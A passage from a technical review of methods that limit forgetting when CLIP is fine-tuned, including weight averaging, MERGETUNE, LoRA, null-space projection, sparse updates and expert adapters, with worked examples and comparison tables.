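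Averaging outputs helps when the two models make different mistakes and each is more confident when it is right. Suppose the original model scores a sketch of a lemon 5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", and the fine-tuned model scores it 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the answer is correct. On a photograph, the fine-tuned model might be right by three points and the original wrong by one, and the average would again be correct.

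Wortsman and colleagues checked this for models that differed only in the linear head, because averaging their weights is exactly the same as averaging their outputs. The original and fine-tuned models' predictions differed more often than those of two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet. The fine-tuned model had a larger gap between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the original model had a larger gap under distribution shift. When their predictions differed on a shifted image, the averaged model's prediction matched the original model's more often than the fine-tuned model's, except on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

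For full fine-tuning the argument is only approximate, because the outputs are no longer linear in the weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how the loss varies along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights, and how the errors on ImageNet and on shifted images are related. They mention a conjecture that the middle of the line lies closer to the centre of a low-loss basin, but that conjecture concerned two models trained on the same data.

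The quadratic model explains part of the result. As in the one-weight example, a model halfway between the two optima has three quarters of the improvement on the new task and one quarter of the damage to the old one.

This explains why the middle of the line is a good compromise, but not why it does better than both ends on the same test. That happens only if the loss on shifted images is lowest somewhere between θ0 and θ1. This is plausible because those images show the same classes as the fine-tuning data, so part of what the model learns from ImageNet photographs also applies to sketches. This reason to expect an improvement doesn't apply to a task with unrelated classes.

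### The link between averaging and L2-SP

Averaging and L2-SP give the same models in one special case. Suppose the new loss is ½h‖θ − θ1‖², which has the same curvature h along every weight and is lowest at θ1. Training with an L2-SP penalty of strength λ then ends at (hθ1 + λθ0)/(h + λ), which is θ(α) with α = h/(h + λ). For example, λ = h gives α = 0.5, and λ = 3h gives α = 0.25. Averaging after one fine-tuning run therefore gives every model that separate L2-SP runs with different values of λ would give.

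The two methods give different results when the curvatures differ. L2-SP moves weight i a fraction hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ) of the way to its new optimum, so it most restricts the weights that matter least to the new task, while averaging keeps the same fraction of every change. The table compares the methods on two weights that both start at 0 and have a new optimum of 1, with new-task curvatures of 4 and 0.25. The comparison is at equal new-task loss, under two assumptions about the old task.

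| Method | Final weights | New loss | Old loss, curvatures 1 and 1 | Old loss, curvatures 4 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| Averaging, α ≈ 0.73 | (0.73, 0.73) | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.12 |

L2-SP is better if the old task is equally sensitive to all weights. Averaging is better if the old and new tasks are sensitive to the same weights, which seems likely when both involve recognising objects in photographs.

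Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that the connection also holds at the level of single training steps, without any assumption about the shape of the loss. With learning rate η, a gradient step on the penalised loss L + ½λ‖θ − θ0‖² is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ0 − η∇L.

The first two terms are a weighted average of the current and original weights. With η = 0.01 and λ = 10, for example, each step moves the model a tenth of the way back to θ0 and then adds the usual update. Every later step shrinks that update's contribution by a tenth. L2-SP therefore averages a little at every step, so it computes its gradients at weights that stay near θ0. WiSE-FT averages once, after fine-tuning with no penalty for moving away from θ0.

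Averaging during training can overshoot the original weights if ηλ exceeds 1. With penalties that scale λ by each weight's importance, such as EWC, ηλ may exceed 1 for just a few weights. In one experiment by Lubana and colleagues, five such weights out of 1.2 million were enough to make EWC unstable. They fixed this by averaging in a separate step with a bounded coefficient.

Experiments with CLIP roughly agree with the algebra. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found that varying α along one line reproduced the trade-off curves they got from L2-SP, early stopping and changing the training settings, each of which needed many separate runs.

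### Retention on other tasks

The WiSE-FT results above are for distribution shift. Ilharco and colleagues asked whether averaging also preserves accuracy on unrelated tasks, and designed a variant, PAINT, to do this. It differs from WiSE-FT in two ways. The classification head is made of CLIP's text vectors and stays frozen, so the averaged encoder still works with any text prompt. The user also chooses α with held-out images from both the new task and a "supported" task that the model should still do well. Usually the supported task was ImageNet, and the chosen α gave the highest mean accuracy on the two tasks.

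When applied separately to nine tasks on which CLIP ViT-L/14 is weak, including Stanford Cars, EuroSAT, MNIST and traffic signs, PAINT raised accuracy on the new task by 15 to 60 points and kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. Replacing ImageNet with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 or STL-10 as the supported task led to similar values of α. This is encouraging for someone who cannot test every ability that matters, although all five datasets show common things on which CLIP is already accurate.

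Fine-tuning changed the weights and features of larger models less, and a single α came closer to giving them the best accuracy on both tasks. ResNet versions of CLIP did worse than vision transformers of similar size.

Averaging can even improve accuracy on classes that were not in the fine-tuning data. Ilharco and colleagues split the EuroSAT classes in half and applied PAINT to the first half. Accuracy on the second half rose by 7.3 points.

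Averaging did much worse on MTIL, where Zheng and colleagues ran WiSE-FT over all eleven tasks in sequence. The figures are Transfer and Last scores for ViT-B/16.

| Method | Transfer, order I | Last, order I | Transfer, order II | Last, order II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 | 46.6 | 67.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 52.3 | 77.7 | 51.0 | 72.2 |

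Averaging the weights restored less than a third of the lost zero-shot accuracy in order I and less than a quarter in order II. With weight averaging, the model's mean accuracy on Stanford Cars before training on it was 26.8% in order I, compared with 64.7% for the original CLIP and 20.5% for plain fine-tuning. A method can therefore remove all of the accuracy loss under distribution shift and still leave most of the loss on other tasks.

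The length of the sequence is only part of the reason, since how well a single average works evidently also depends on how much damage fine-tuning did. After training on Aircraft alone in order I, WiSE-FT scored 73.5% on Caltech101, better than the 67.1% of plain fine-tuning but about 15 points below the original model. After training on Cars alone in order II, it scored 87.2% on Food, close to the original 88.5%. PAINT may have avoided losses like the one on Caltech101 because it used a larger model and chose α taking a second task into account.

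Other simple methods can do better than averaging. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) changes the loss instead of the weights. It multiplies each training example's loss by exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the original model's loss on that example, so examples the original model handles well count for more. On six image datasets, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned this way had higher average accuracy over old and new data than the same network with weight averaging or an L2 penalty. The paper also reports that combining the new loss with existing methods improves them.

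### Averaging after every task

After each task in a sequence, the user has to decide whether to average the fine-tuned weights with those of the original CLIP or with those from just before that task.

To compare the two choices, suppose for simplicity that α = 0.5 and that every task changes the weights by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the model's state. Averaging with the original after each task halves all the change accumulated so far, so the first task's contribution falls to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. Averaging with the previous model halves only the newest change and leaves earlier changes as they were. The table shows the results after eleven tasks, with the change from one round of plain fine-tuning counted as 1.

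| Average with | First task's change that remains | Total distance from θ0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| Previous model | 50% | 5.5 |
| Nothing | 100% | 11 |

The first option keeps the model close to CLIP but erases what it learned from fine-tuning. The second preserves the new skills, but the model keeps drifting from CLIP. If the damage rises with the square of the distance, the second option causes a quarter as much damage as plain fine-tuning, but still about 30 times as much as fine-tuning on one task.

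Real tasks don't all move the weights in the same direction, and later training can restore some of what averaging removed. Still, Zheng and colleagues found the pattern this calculation predicts. When they added each kind of averaging to distillation, averaging with the previous model worked better, because repeated averaging with the original lost newly learned knowledge. Averaging with the previous model raised Transfer from 58.9% to 61.7% but lowered Last from 83.8% to 83.3%. A running average of snapshots taken during training did slightly better on both scores.

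Ilharco and colleagues had more success with sequences. They applied PAINT to their nine tasks one after another, starting each round from the previous round's averaged model and choosing α with images from the tasks seen so far. Their measure gives equal weight to the new tasks and the supported ones. On this measure, plain sequential fine-tuning left ViT-B/32 4.6 points below the original model, while averaging put it 11 points above. They say averaging greatly reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Their measure is easier to score well on than Transfer, because half of it comes from tasks the model has trained on.

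### Merging several models

A user who can fine-tune on each task separately doesn't need to fine-tune on them in sequence. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) summarises how weight averaging grew from combining two models to combining many. "Model soups" average several fine-tuned versions of one model to make it more robust, which requires training them all. Another line of work uses the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, τ = θ1 − θ0, called a task vector. WiSE-FT then amounts to adding α times the task vector to the original weights, and a user can add the vectors of several tasks to get one model that does them all.

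Task vectors may interfere with each other, for instance when one task raises a weight and another lowers it. TIES reduces this interference by dropping small changes and choosing one direction for each weight. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Ilharco and colleagues tested the simplest form of merging by fine-tuning a copy of CLIP on each of their nine tasks, averaging the copies, and then averaging the result with the original. This did worse than training on the tasks in sequence, and fell further behind training on all of them together. Averaging probably dilutes each task's change, which counts for at most a ninth of the result. Joint training with PAINT, which needs all the data at once, produced a single ViT-L/14 model within half a point of nine specialised ones.

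### MERGETUNE

Plain averaging takes whatever lies on the line between two models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, instead continue training after fine-tuning, in search of weights w that are connected to both models by low-loss lines. Ideally, every model between w and θ0 would have a low pre-training loss L₀, and every model between w and θ1 a low loss L₁ on the new task. The objective would be the average, over α between 0 and 1, of

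L₀(θ0 + α(w − θ0)) + L₁(θ1 + α(w − θ1)).

The second term needs only the new task's data. The first needs CLIP's private training data, so Wang and colleagues replace it with the quadratic approximation. They assume that the gradient of L₀ at θ0 is zero and that its curvature is the same number μ in every direction. Then

L₀(θ0 + α(w − θ0)) ≈ L₀(θ0) + ½μα²‖w − θ0‖².

The first part is constant, and the factor in front of the squared distance becomes a strength λ that the user sets. After giving the new-task loss at w a term of its own, they minimise

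L₁(w) + λ‖w − θ0‖² + β · averageα L₁(θ1 + α(w − θ1)).

In practice, the method computes the last average from five or ten evenly spaced values of α. It trains only the path to the fine-tuned model and replaces the path to the original model with the L2-SP penalty. It therefore never checks whether models on the path to the original still work, and it shares that penalty's weakness of treating all directions as equally sensitive.

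The weights w can be those of a whole model or a linear head, or they can be the class vectors produced by a learned prompt. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies for a ViT-B/16 fully fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| TIES | 82.3 | 60.3 |
| DARE | 81.1 | 53.4 |
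| MERGETUNE | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| MERGETUNE, then WiSE-FT | 82.2 | 62.9 |

Most of the improvement under distribution shift comes from simply averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, which needs no further training. MERGETUNE adds 1.7 points, and averaging its weights with those of the original model adds another 0.6.

The gains look larger for learned prompts. On the 11 datasets with base and new classes, MERGETUNE lowered CoOp's accuracy on base classes from 82.69% to 80.82% but raised it on new classes from 63.22% to 73.97%. The harmonic mean of the two rose from 71.66 to 77.24, while TIES and DARE lowered it to 66.32 and 70.59. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original and fine-tuned models can lie too far apart to merge directly, though WiSE-FT's success in the table above suggests that this isn't a general problem.

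It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the low-loss path. Wang and colleagues note that, for prompts, their method without the path term reduces to KgCoOp. KgCoOp already has a harmonic mean of 77.01, only 0.23 below CoOp with MERGETUNE. Starting from KgCoOp, MERGETUNE reached 77.98. In tests on four of the datasets, Marouf and colleagues removed the distance penalty and kept the path term. The average harmonic mean was 79.26, slightly below the 79.52 of CoOp alone. With the penalty restored, it was 81.48.

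A CoOp prompt trained on ImageNet averaged 63.88% on ten unrelated datasets, below the original CLIP's 65.24%. MERGETUNE raised this to 65.80%. But prompt learning keeps both encoders frozen, so MERGETUNE had no damaged encoder to repair. Wang and colleagues tested their fully fine-tuned models only under distribution shift, where averaging was already known to work.

### Two prompts instead of one

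MERGETUNE still trains one set of weights on two objectives whose gradients conflict. Marouf and colleagues' decoupled mode connectivity replaces its single prompt with two, both starting from the same fine-tuned prompt. The specialised prompt trains on the base classes, with an added term that discourages its class probabilities from drifting from CLIP's. The general prompt trains to keep its text vectors close to CLIP's.

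On their own, the two prompts could end up as unrelated classifiers. A third loss term therefore picks a random α at each step, blends the two sets of text vectors as

f(α) = f_general + α(f_specialised − f_general),

rescales them to length 1, and requires the blend to classify the base classes well. The user then fixes α = 0.2, computes the blended vectors once and uses them like those of any ordinary prompt.

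Any gain from having two sets of weights has to come from the larger space of a prompt, where the line between the two sets can pass through classifiers that no single prompt reached in training. With only one weight and two quadratic losses, each version of the weight could reach its own optimum, but every blend of the two would be a compromise that some penalty strength could also have reached.

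Marouf and colleagues report small gains over their own runs of MERGETUNE. The table shows the average of the harmonic means for the 11 datasets. The first column of numbers gives the same average for the published results of each starting method.

| Starting method | Published result | With MERGETUNE | With two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 70.83 | 76.45 | 77.23 |
| KgCoOp | 76.71 | 76.43 | 76.76 |
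| MMA | 79.72 | 72.58 | 73.16 |

The advantage over MERGETUNE is 0.78 points for CoOp, with gains on nine datasets, and 0.33 points for KgCoOp, with gains on eight. But KgCoOp's final result is practically the same as its published result before any continued training. With MMA, which adds small trainable modules to CLIP's encoders, both methods ended far below the published figure. The two sets of text vectors also became nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, so blending them had almost no effect.

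The penalty that keeps the general prompt near CLIP matters most. Without it, both prompts specialised in the base classes, and the average on four datasets fell to 78.07, below MERGETUNE's 81.48. Adding the penalty raised the average to 81.84, and the extra term on the specialised prompt raised it to 81.95.

Training the general prompt also helped. When Marouf and colleagues replaced it with CLIP's own text vectors, as plain averaging would, the harmonic mean at α = 0.2 dropped by 2.5 points on Flowers102, 1.8 on Stanford Cars and 7.4 on EuroSAT. The trained prompt is a better endpoint for averaging than the original because it stays close to CLIP but keeps some of what it learned in fine-tuning.

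Choosing α remains difficult. Marouf and colleagues acknowledge that the best value cannot be found from the base classes alone, so they also used the new classes of Flowers102 and Caltech101 to choose 0.2. On eight other datasets, results with 0.2 were on average only 0.18 points below those with the best value for each. Nearly all other pairs of datasets would have led to a similar choice, which suggests that a user could take α from other tasks that have test data for new classes.

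## Changing only part of the model

Weight averaging keeps the same fraction of every change that fine-tuning has made. Other methods limit in advance which changes training can make. Low-rank updates, null-space projection and sparse updates alter the pretrained weights only in restricted ways. Learned prompts and expert adapters are small added parts that are trained while those weights stay frozen.

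### Low-rank updates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is much smaller than m and n, and the constant α sets the scale of the correction. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the user can add the correction to W₀, so the model runs as fast as before.

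An attention matrix in the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. With r = 8, A and B together have 2 × 8 × 768 = 12,288 entries, or 2.1% as many. Xia applied LoRA to two such matrices in each of the 12 blocks, for a total of 294,912 trained entries. Those runs also trained all 393,216 entries of the matrix that produces the final image vector, without a rank limit.

For an input x, the correction adds (α/r)B(Ax) to the layer's output. Since Ax contains only r numbers, the output can change in at most r independent directions, and an input with Ax = 0 is unaffected. The rank limit does not restrict the size of the change, since multiplying B by 100 makes the correction 100 times larger without changing its rank.

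Even a small rank-one correction can do serious harm. Suppose W₀ is the 768 × 768 identity matrix, which copies its input, and only the first number in the input distinguishes cats from dogs. Subtracting 1 from the top-left entry of W₀ replaces that number with 0 in the output, so no later layer can tell cats from dogs using this layer's output. The correction is only 3.6% as large as W₀, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries.

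### LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate

Researchers often train LoRA and full fine-tuning at different learning rates, so a difference in retention may come from the learning rate rather than the method. In April 2026, Xia compared the two methods on EuroSAT and Oxford-IIIT Pets at the same four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5·10⁻⁵. Five random seeds per setting gave 80 runs, and each row of the table averages 20 of them. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 60.2% on CIFAR-100.

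| Task | Method | Accuracy on the task | Zero-shot CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 99.0 | 11.3 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.6 | 45.1 |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.9 | 8.5 |
| Pets | LoRA | 70.8 | 58.0 |

The averages for Pets overstate both how much LoRA retains and how poorly it learns the new task, because they include the lowest learning rate, where LoRA barely learned the breeds. On EuroSAT at the highest learning rate, LoRA reached 98.8%, close to the best result for full fine-tuning, and still kept far more of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 than full fine-tuning did.

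At the same learning rate, however, LoRA and full fine-tuning can change W by different amounts. With the Adam optimiser, the first step changes each trained number by about the learning rate η. These numbers are the entries of W itself in full fine-tuning, but in LoRA they are the entries of B, whose effect on W depends on A and on α/r. With α = 16, r = 8 and a common way of initialising A, the first step changes each entry of W by only about η/8. Part of LoRA's advantage at equal learning rates may therefore come from taking smaller steps. For language models, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends a learning rate of 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3·10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

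In a later study, from November 2026, Xia chose each method's learning rate by its validation accuracy. LoRA still retained more zero-shot ability than full fine-tuning, although it was 14 points less accurate on traffic signs. The size of the gap in retention is less certain. After six epochs on a smaller Pets training set, the best full fine-tuning setting kept 22% of the model's CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 8% after 30 epochs on the larger set.

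Averaging weights can produce a similar trade-off. Xia fully fine-tuned a model on EuroSAT, then averaged its weights equally with the original ones. The averaged model reached 94.5% on EuroSAT and kept 90.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%.

The April study gives little evidence about the best rank. It fine-tuned on EuroSAT once at each rank, and CIFAR-100 accuracy afterwards was 40.5% at rank 4, 47.3% at rank 8 and 39.4% at rank 16. If α stays fixed, doubling r also halves the factor α/r, so changing the rank changes the step size too. In language models, *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that the effective step size αη/r seemed to be the decisive setting. The April study's second zero-shot test, on Flowers102, is unusable. The original model scored 0.2%, below the 1% expected from guessing, whereas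 Zheng and colleagues measured 71.0% for the similar ViT-B/16. The class names and labels probably did not match.

*Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that LoRA also retained more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning on a much larger task. The models were trained on ImageNet and tested on nine other datasets.

| Method | ImageNet | Nine other datasets | Aircraft (one of the nine) |
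|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 66.8 | 24.3 |
| FLYP (all weights) | 82.5 | 52.8 | 8.5 |
| LoRA, r = 4 | 80.0 | 64.9 | 19.6 |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 19.1 |

At rank 4, LoRA avoided 12 of the 14 points that FLYP lost, but gave up 2.5 points on ImageNet. However, FLYP is a weak baseline, because it lost more than plain fine-tuning in experiments by Chopra and colleagues and by Mukhoti and colleagues.

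### Null-space projection

LoRA limits the number of directions in which a layer can change but leaves training to choose them. Null-space projection chooses directions that a given set of inputs does not use. Let X be a table of the features that enter a layer, with one row per input, so that the layer's output is XW. The method has four steps:

1. Run the inputs to be protected through the model and record their features in X.
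2. Find the eigenvectors of XᵀX. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each one measures how strongly the features vary along it, counted from zero.
3. Collect the directions with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix V, and form P = VVᵀ. Multiplying by P keeps the part of a vector that lies along these directions and removes the rest.
4. During training, replace each gradient G with PG.

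No protected feature has any component along the columns of V, so XP = 0. After a step with learning rate η, the layer's output on the protected inputs is

X(W − ηPG) = XW − η(XP)G = XW.

For example, suppose every protected input is a multiple of (1, 1). The unused direction is then (1, −1), and the projection turns the gradient (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). A step along this projected gradient doesn't change the output for (1, 1), because 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The output for the new input (1, 0) changes in proportion to 0.5, so the layer can still learn from it, but only half as fast as it would without the projection.

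A layer's outputs on the protected inputs stay fixed however long training lasts. If every trainable layer follows the rule and the rest of the network is frozen, the whole network's outputs on those inputs also stay fixed, because each layer passes unchanged features to the next.

Peng and colleagues applied this to CLIP in 2025. They train only the feed-forward layers of the image encoder. After each task, they divide XᵀX by its norm and add the result to a running total for that layer. A direction has eigenvalue zero in the total only if it has eigenvalue zero for every task, so the total protects all earlier tasks. The total takes up less than half a gigabyte however many tasks there are.

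In practice the protection is approximate, because CLIP's features use almost every direction at least slightly. Peng and colleagues therefore allow updates along the weakest directions, which together account for up to 15% of the sum of the eigenvalues, so the outputs on earlier tasks can shift a little.

A more basic limit is that the method protects only inputs that someone can run through the model. It therefore cannot protect CLIP's private training images, and during the first task it has no earlier features to protect. Peng and colleagues therefore add distillation from the original model. They tested each part on MTIL with the tasks in order II.

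| Version | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Distillation only | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Projection only | 61.3 | 86.5 |
| Both | 65.2 | 87.6 |

Projection helped more than distillation on tasks the model had trained on, but less on tasks it had not yet seen. Even so, projection alone has a much better Transfer score than the 46.6% that Zheng and colleagues reported for plain sequential fine-tuning. Some of that difference may come from the low learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and freezing most of the encoder. The comparison has no run with these settings but without projection and distillation, so it cannot separate the effect of the settings from that of projection.

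### Choosing directions from the weights alone

A related method needs no stored features. Jo and Kim (2025), in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, look for little-used directions in the weights themselves. They write each attention matrix as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, its singular value decomposition. In each term, the layer takes the component of its input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. Their update is

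ΔW = UMVᵀ,

where U and V contain up to 128 directions with small σᵢ and stay frozen. Only M is trainable, and at that size it has 16,384 entries. After each task they add ΔW to the weights and compute new directions.

This gives a weaker guarantee than projection based on features. Suppose a layer multiplies the first number in its input by 10 and the second by 0.1, turning (1, 5) into (10, 0.5). The second direction has a small σ, so it looks safe to change. But adding 2 to the 0.1 weight changes the output to (10, 10.5). A small σ means that the layer shrinks a direction, but inputs may still vary strongly along it. Jo and Kim acknowledge that their bound applies to the weights and does not fully guarantee the model's outputs.

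It still works well on MTIL. The table gives results for order I. MiLoRA is a variant of LoRA that starts in the directions with small σ but can leave them during training.

| Method | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| LoRA | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| MiLoRA | 62.8 | 77.4 |
| Jo and Kim | 68.6 | 82.8 |
| Peng and colleagues | 68.9 | 86.5 |

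Plain LoRA avoids more than three quarters of the zero-shot loss from sequential fine-tuning, but zero-shot accuracy still drops by 5.5 points. With only five training images per class, it drops by nine points, and accuracy on Stanford Cars falls from 64.7% to 49.5% before the model is trained on that dataset.

Starting in little-used directions is evidently not enough. When Jo and Kim allowed U and V to change during training, their Transfer score fell to 62.6%, about the same as MiLoRA's. The Transfer score was also higher when they adapted only the text encoder (68.5%) than when they adapted only the image encoder (65.1%).

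They also compared updates of the same rank in different directions. At rank 128, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.6 points with the smallest-σ directions, 4.4 with the largest and 4.6 with random ones. With the smallest-σ directions, the drop grew from 1.5 points at rank 32 to 5.1 at rank 256. Both rank and direction therefore affect forgetting, although this experiment measured only tasks the model had trained on.

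### Updating a small set of chosen weights

Sparse methods update only selected individual weights. *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update* (Zhang, Janson and colleagues, 2023) chooses them from the first layer of the feed-forward part of each transformer block. These layers contain about a third of CLIP's weights. Before training on a new task, the method averages the gradient of the task's loss over a sample of images and selects the weights whose average gradients are largest in absolute value. Training then changes only these weights, about 3% of the model.

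To first order, changing weight i by a small amount δᵢ changes the loss on the new task by about gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that weight. For a given size of change, changing the weights with the largest gradients in magnitude therefore reduces the loss most, which is why the method selects them. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalizes changes to the weights that mattered to an old task.

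Zhang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 7% on new tasks across six datasets, including birds, aircraft, cars and traffic signs, with a loss of about one point on a control set of varied classes. They also replay stored examples from earlier tasks, so the sparse update may not be the only cause of these results.

The selection rule does not measure whether a weight matters to old abilities. Suppose the new loss has slopes of 3 and 1 along two weights, and the old loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along the same weights. Reducing the new loss by 0.3 takes a change of 0.1 in the first weight or 0.3 in the second. The rule selects the first, which raises the old loss by 0.5, although changing the second would have raised it by only 0.045. The method relies on the hypothesis that different weights specialise in different tasks, and the small loss on the control set suggests that the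 hypothesis held well enough in these experiments.

### A frozen encoder is not enough

A model can lose generality even with both encoders frozen, as CoOp's average drop of 11 points on unseen classes showed. Wang and colleagues list CoOp's results by dataset. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Trained classes, CLIP | Trained classes, CoOp | Unseen classes, CLIP | Unseen classes, CoOp |
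|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 | 69.3 | 82.7 | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Flowers102 | 72.1 | 97.6 | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 63.4 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 60.4 |
| Aircraft | 27.2 | 40.4 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Food-101 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 91.2 | 93.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Zero-shot ability declines because all classes share the learned prompt, so changing it moves the text vectors of every class. Training fits the prompt only to the trained classes. The image vectors don't change, but the text vectors for unseen classes may no longer match them.

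Training only a few parameters does not protect zero-shot ability either. For ViT-B/16, a prompt of four learned vectors has only 2,048 entries, far fewer than a LoRA correction to one attention matrix, yet training it can still cause damage. That damage is easy to undo, because removing the prompt restores the original model.

Other methods that keep CLIP's own weights frozen avoid this loss on average. MaPLe, which learns linked prompts in both encoders, scores 75.1% on unseen classes, and MMA scores 76.8%, both slightly above the original model. Continued training can also repair an existing prompt, as MERGETUNE does for CoOp.

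### Expert adapters

With expert adapters, the user keeps the original model intact and applies new training only to images that resemble the new tasks. DIMoE-Adapters, which Qin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, adds small LoRA modules called experts to the feed-forward layers of a frozen CLIP. For features x entering such a layer, the output is

y = x + Σᵢ wᵢEᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ is an expert and wᵢ its weight. A router, itself a small network, sets the weights and activates only the experts it rates most highly. Each task gets its own router. Training adds experts where learning is unstable and removes those that contribute little. Once a task is finished, its router and experts stay frozen, but routers for later tasks can still use those experts.

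At test time, the system first decides whether an image belongs to any trained task. It has grouped each task's training features into clusters and stored the centre and spread of each one. Its score for a cluster is

−½d² − ½ ln|Σ|,

where d is the distance from the centre in units of the cluster's spread, and |Σ| grows with that spread. The task with the best-scoring cluster wins, but if its score is below a threshold, the image goes to the original CLIP. For a cluster with |Σ| = 1, an image at distance 1 scores −0.5 and one at distance 4 scores −8. A threshold of −4 would send the first to the experts and the second to CLIP.

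Qin and colleagues tested simpler versions on MTIL in order I. "Fallback" means sending unfamiliar images to the original CLIP.

| Version | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Adapters alone | 49.0 | 72.5 |
| One shared router, no fallback | 54.9 | 68.5 |
| One shared router, with fallback | 69.1 | 68.0 |
| One router per task, with fallback | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Full method | 69.3 | 89.0 |

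Nearly all the protection of zero-shot ability comes from the fallback. With adapters alone, Transfer fell 20 points, almost as much as with plain sequential fine-tuning of all the weights, even though CLIP was frozen. With the full method, average accuracy on CIFAR-100, Food and Stanford Cars before training on them was the same as the original model's. The full method's Last score almost matches the 89.2% average of eleven separately fine-tuned models.

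Experts without suitable safeguards can also lose zero-shot ability when the training data are captions. *CLIP-FMoE* reports that plain fine-tuning on detailed descriptions lowered zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%, and that two earlier expert designs still lowered it by about 3%. A new gate for combining experts reduced the loss to under 1%.

### The risk moves to the router

A frozen copy of CLIP helps only with the images routed to it. If the threshold for using the trained experts is too low, unfamiliar images go to experts trained on something else. If it is too high, images from trained tasks go to the original model and don't benefit from the training.

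Woo and colleagues measured routing errors in COMET, their own system, whose experts are separate small CLIP models. After training on the ten datasets of X-TAIL, COMET sent 2.6% of 80,939 test images to the wrong expert. The wrong experts still classified 52.5% of those images correctly, so only about 1.2% of all images were both misrouted and misclassified. All the test images came from trained tasks, each of which had a right expert, so the figures do not show what happens to images from a task the system has never seen.

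MoE-Adapters, an earlier method that also keeps the original CLIP for unseen tasks, did badly on a harder test. On Woo and colleagues' four medical and microscope datasets, its Transfer score was 7.7%, lower than the 10.6% of plain fine-tuning. It still performed very well on the trained tasks, with a Last score of 93.2% against 54.3% for plain fine-tuning. The new datasets may have looked similar enough to the trained ones for the router to choose the experts instead of the original CLIP, and the model also had to choose among the classes of all four datasets.

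The routing rule can also noticeably affect results on MTIL, but the size of the effect is unclear. *CMAP* (Mandalika, 2026) compares each image with the average text vector of each task's class names, while an earlier method compared it with stored image statistics. In one table, the Transfer score is 73.6% with text-based routing and 69.2% with the older rule. The results for the older rule match the published results of the complete earlier method on all three MTIL scores, so the comparison probably changes more than the routing. In another table, removing text-based routing lowers Transfer only to 71.3%. The headline results in the paper's abstract also differ from those in its tables.

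Experts also add parameters. DIMoE-Adapters trains 39.5 million, about a quarter as many as CLIP ViT-B/16 contains. COMET stores about 551 million after ten tasks, although it uses only some of them for each image. Methods that merge their updates into the original weights, such as Jo and Kim's, add no parameters to the finished model.

Expert adapters avoid eroding the shared weights by leaving them unchanged. They cannot repair an encoder that fine-tuning has already damaged, and an image sent to the original CLIP does not benefit from what the experts have learned. Someone who needs a single updated encoder, for example to supply image features to a larger system, still has to change the shared weights and limit the effect on the encoder's output.

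## Constraining outputs and features instead of weights

Someone who has to update CLIP's shared weights can also limit changes in what the model computes instead of changes in the weights. A penalty on weight distance discourages some harmless changes, because weights that are far apart can compute the same function. It also doesn't account for how much each step changes the output. Suppose the original weights of the model f(x) = vbx are (v, b) = (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to v changes the output by 1%, while adding 0.1 to b doubles it. L2-SP penalizes both steps equally, whereas a penalty on output changes penalizes almost only the second.

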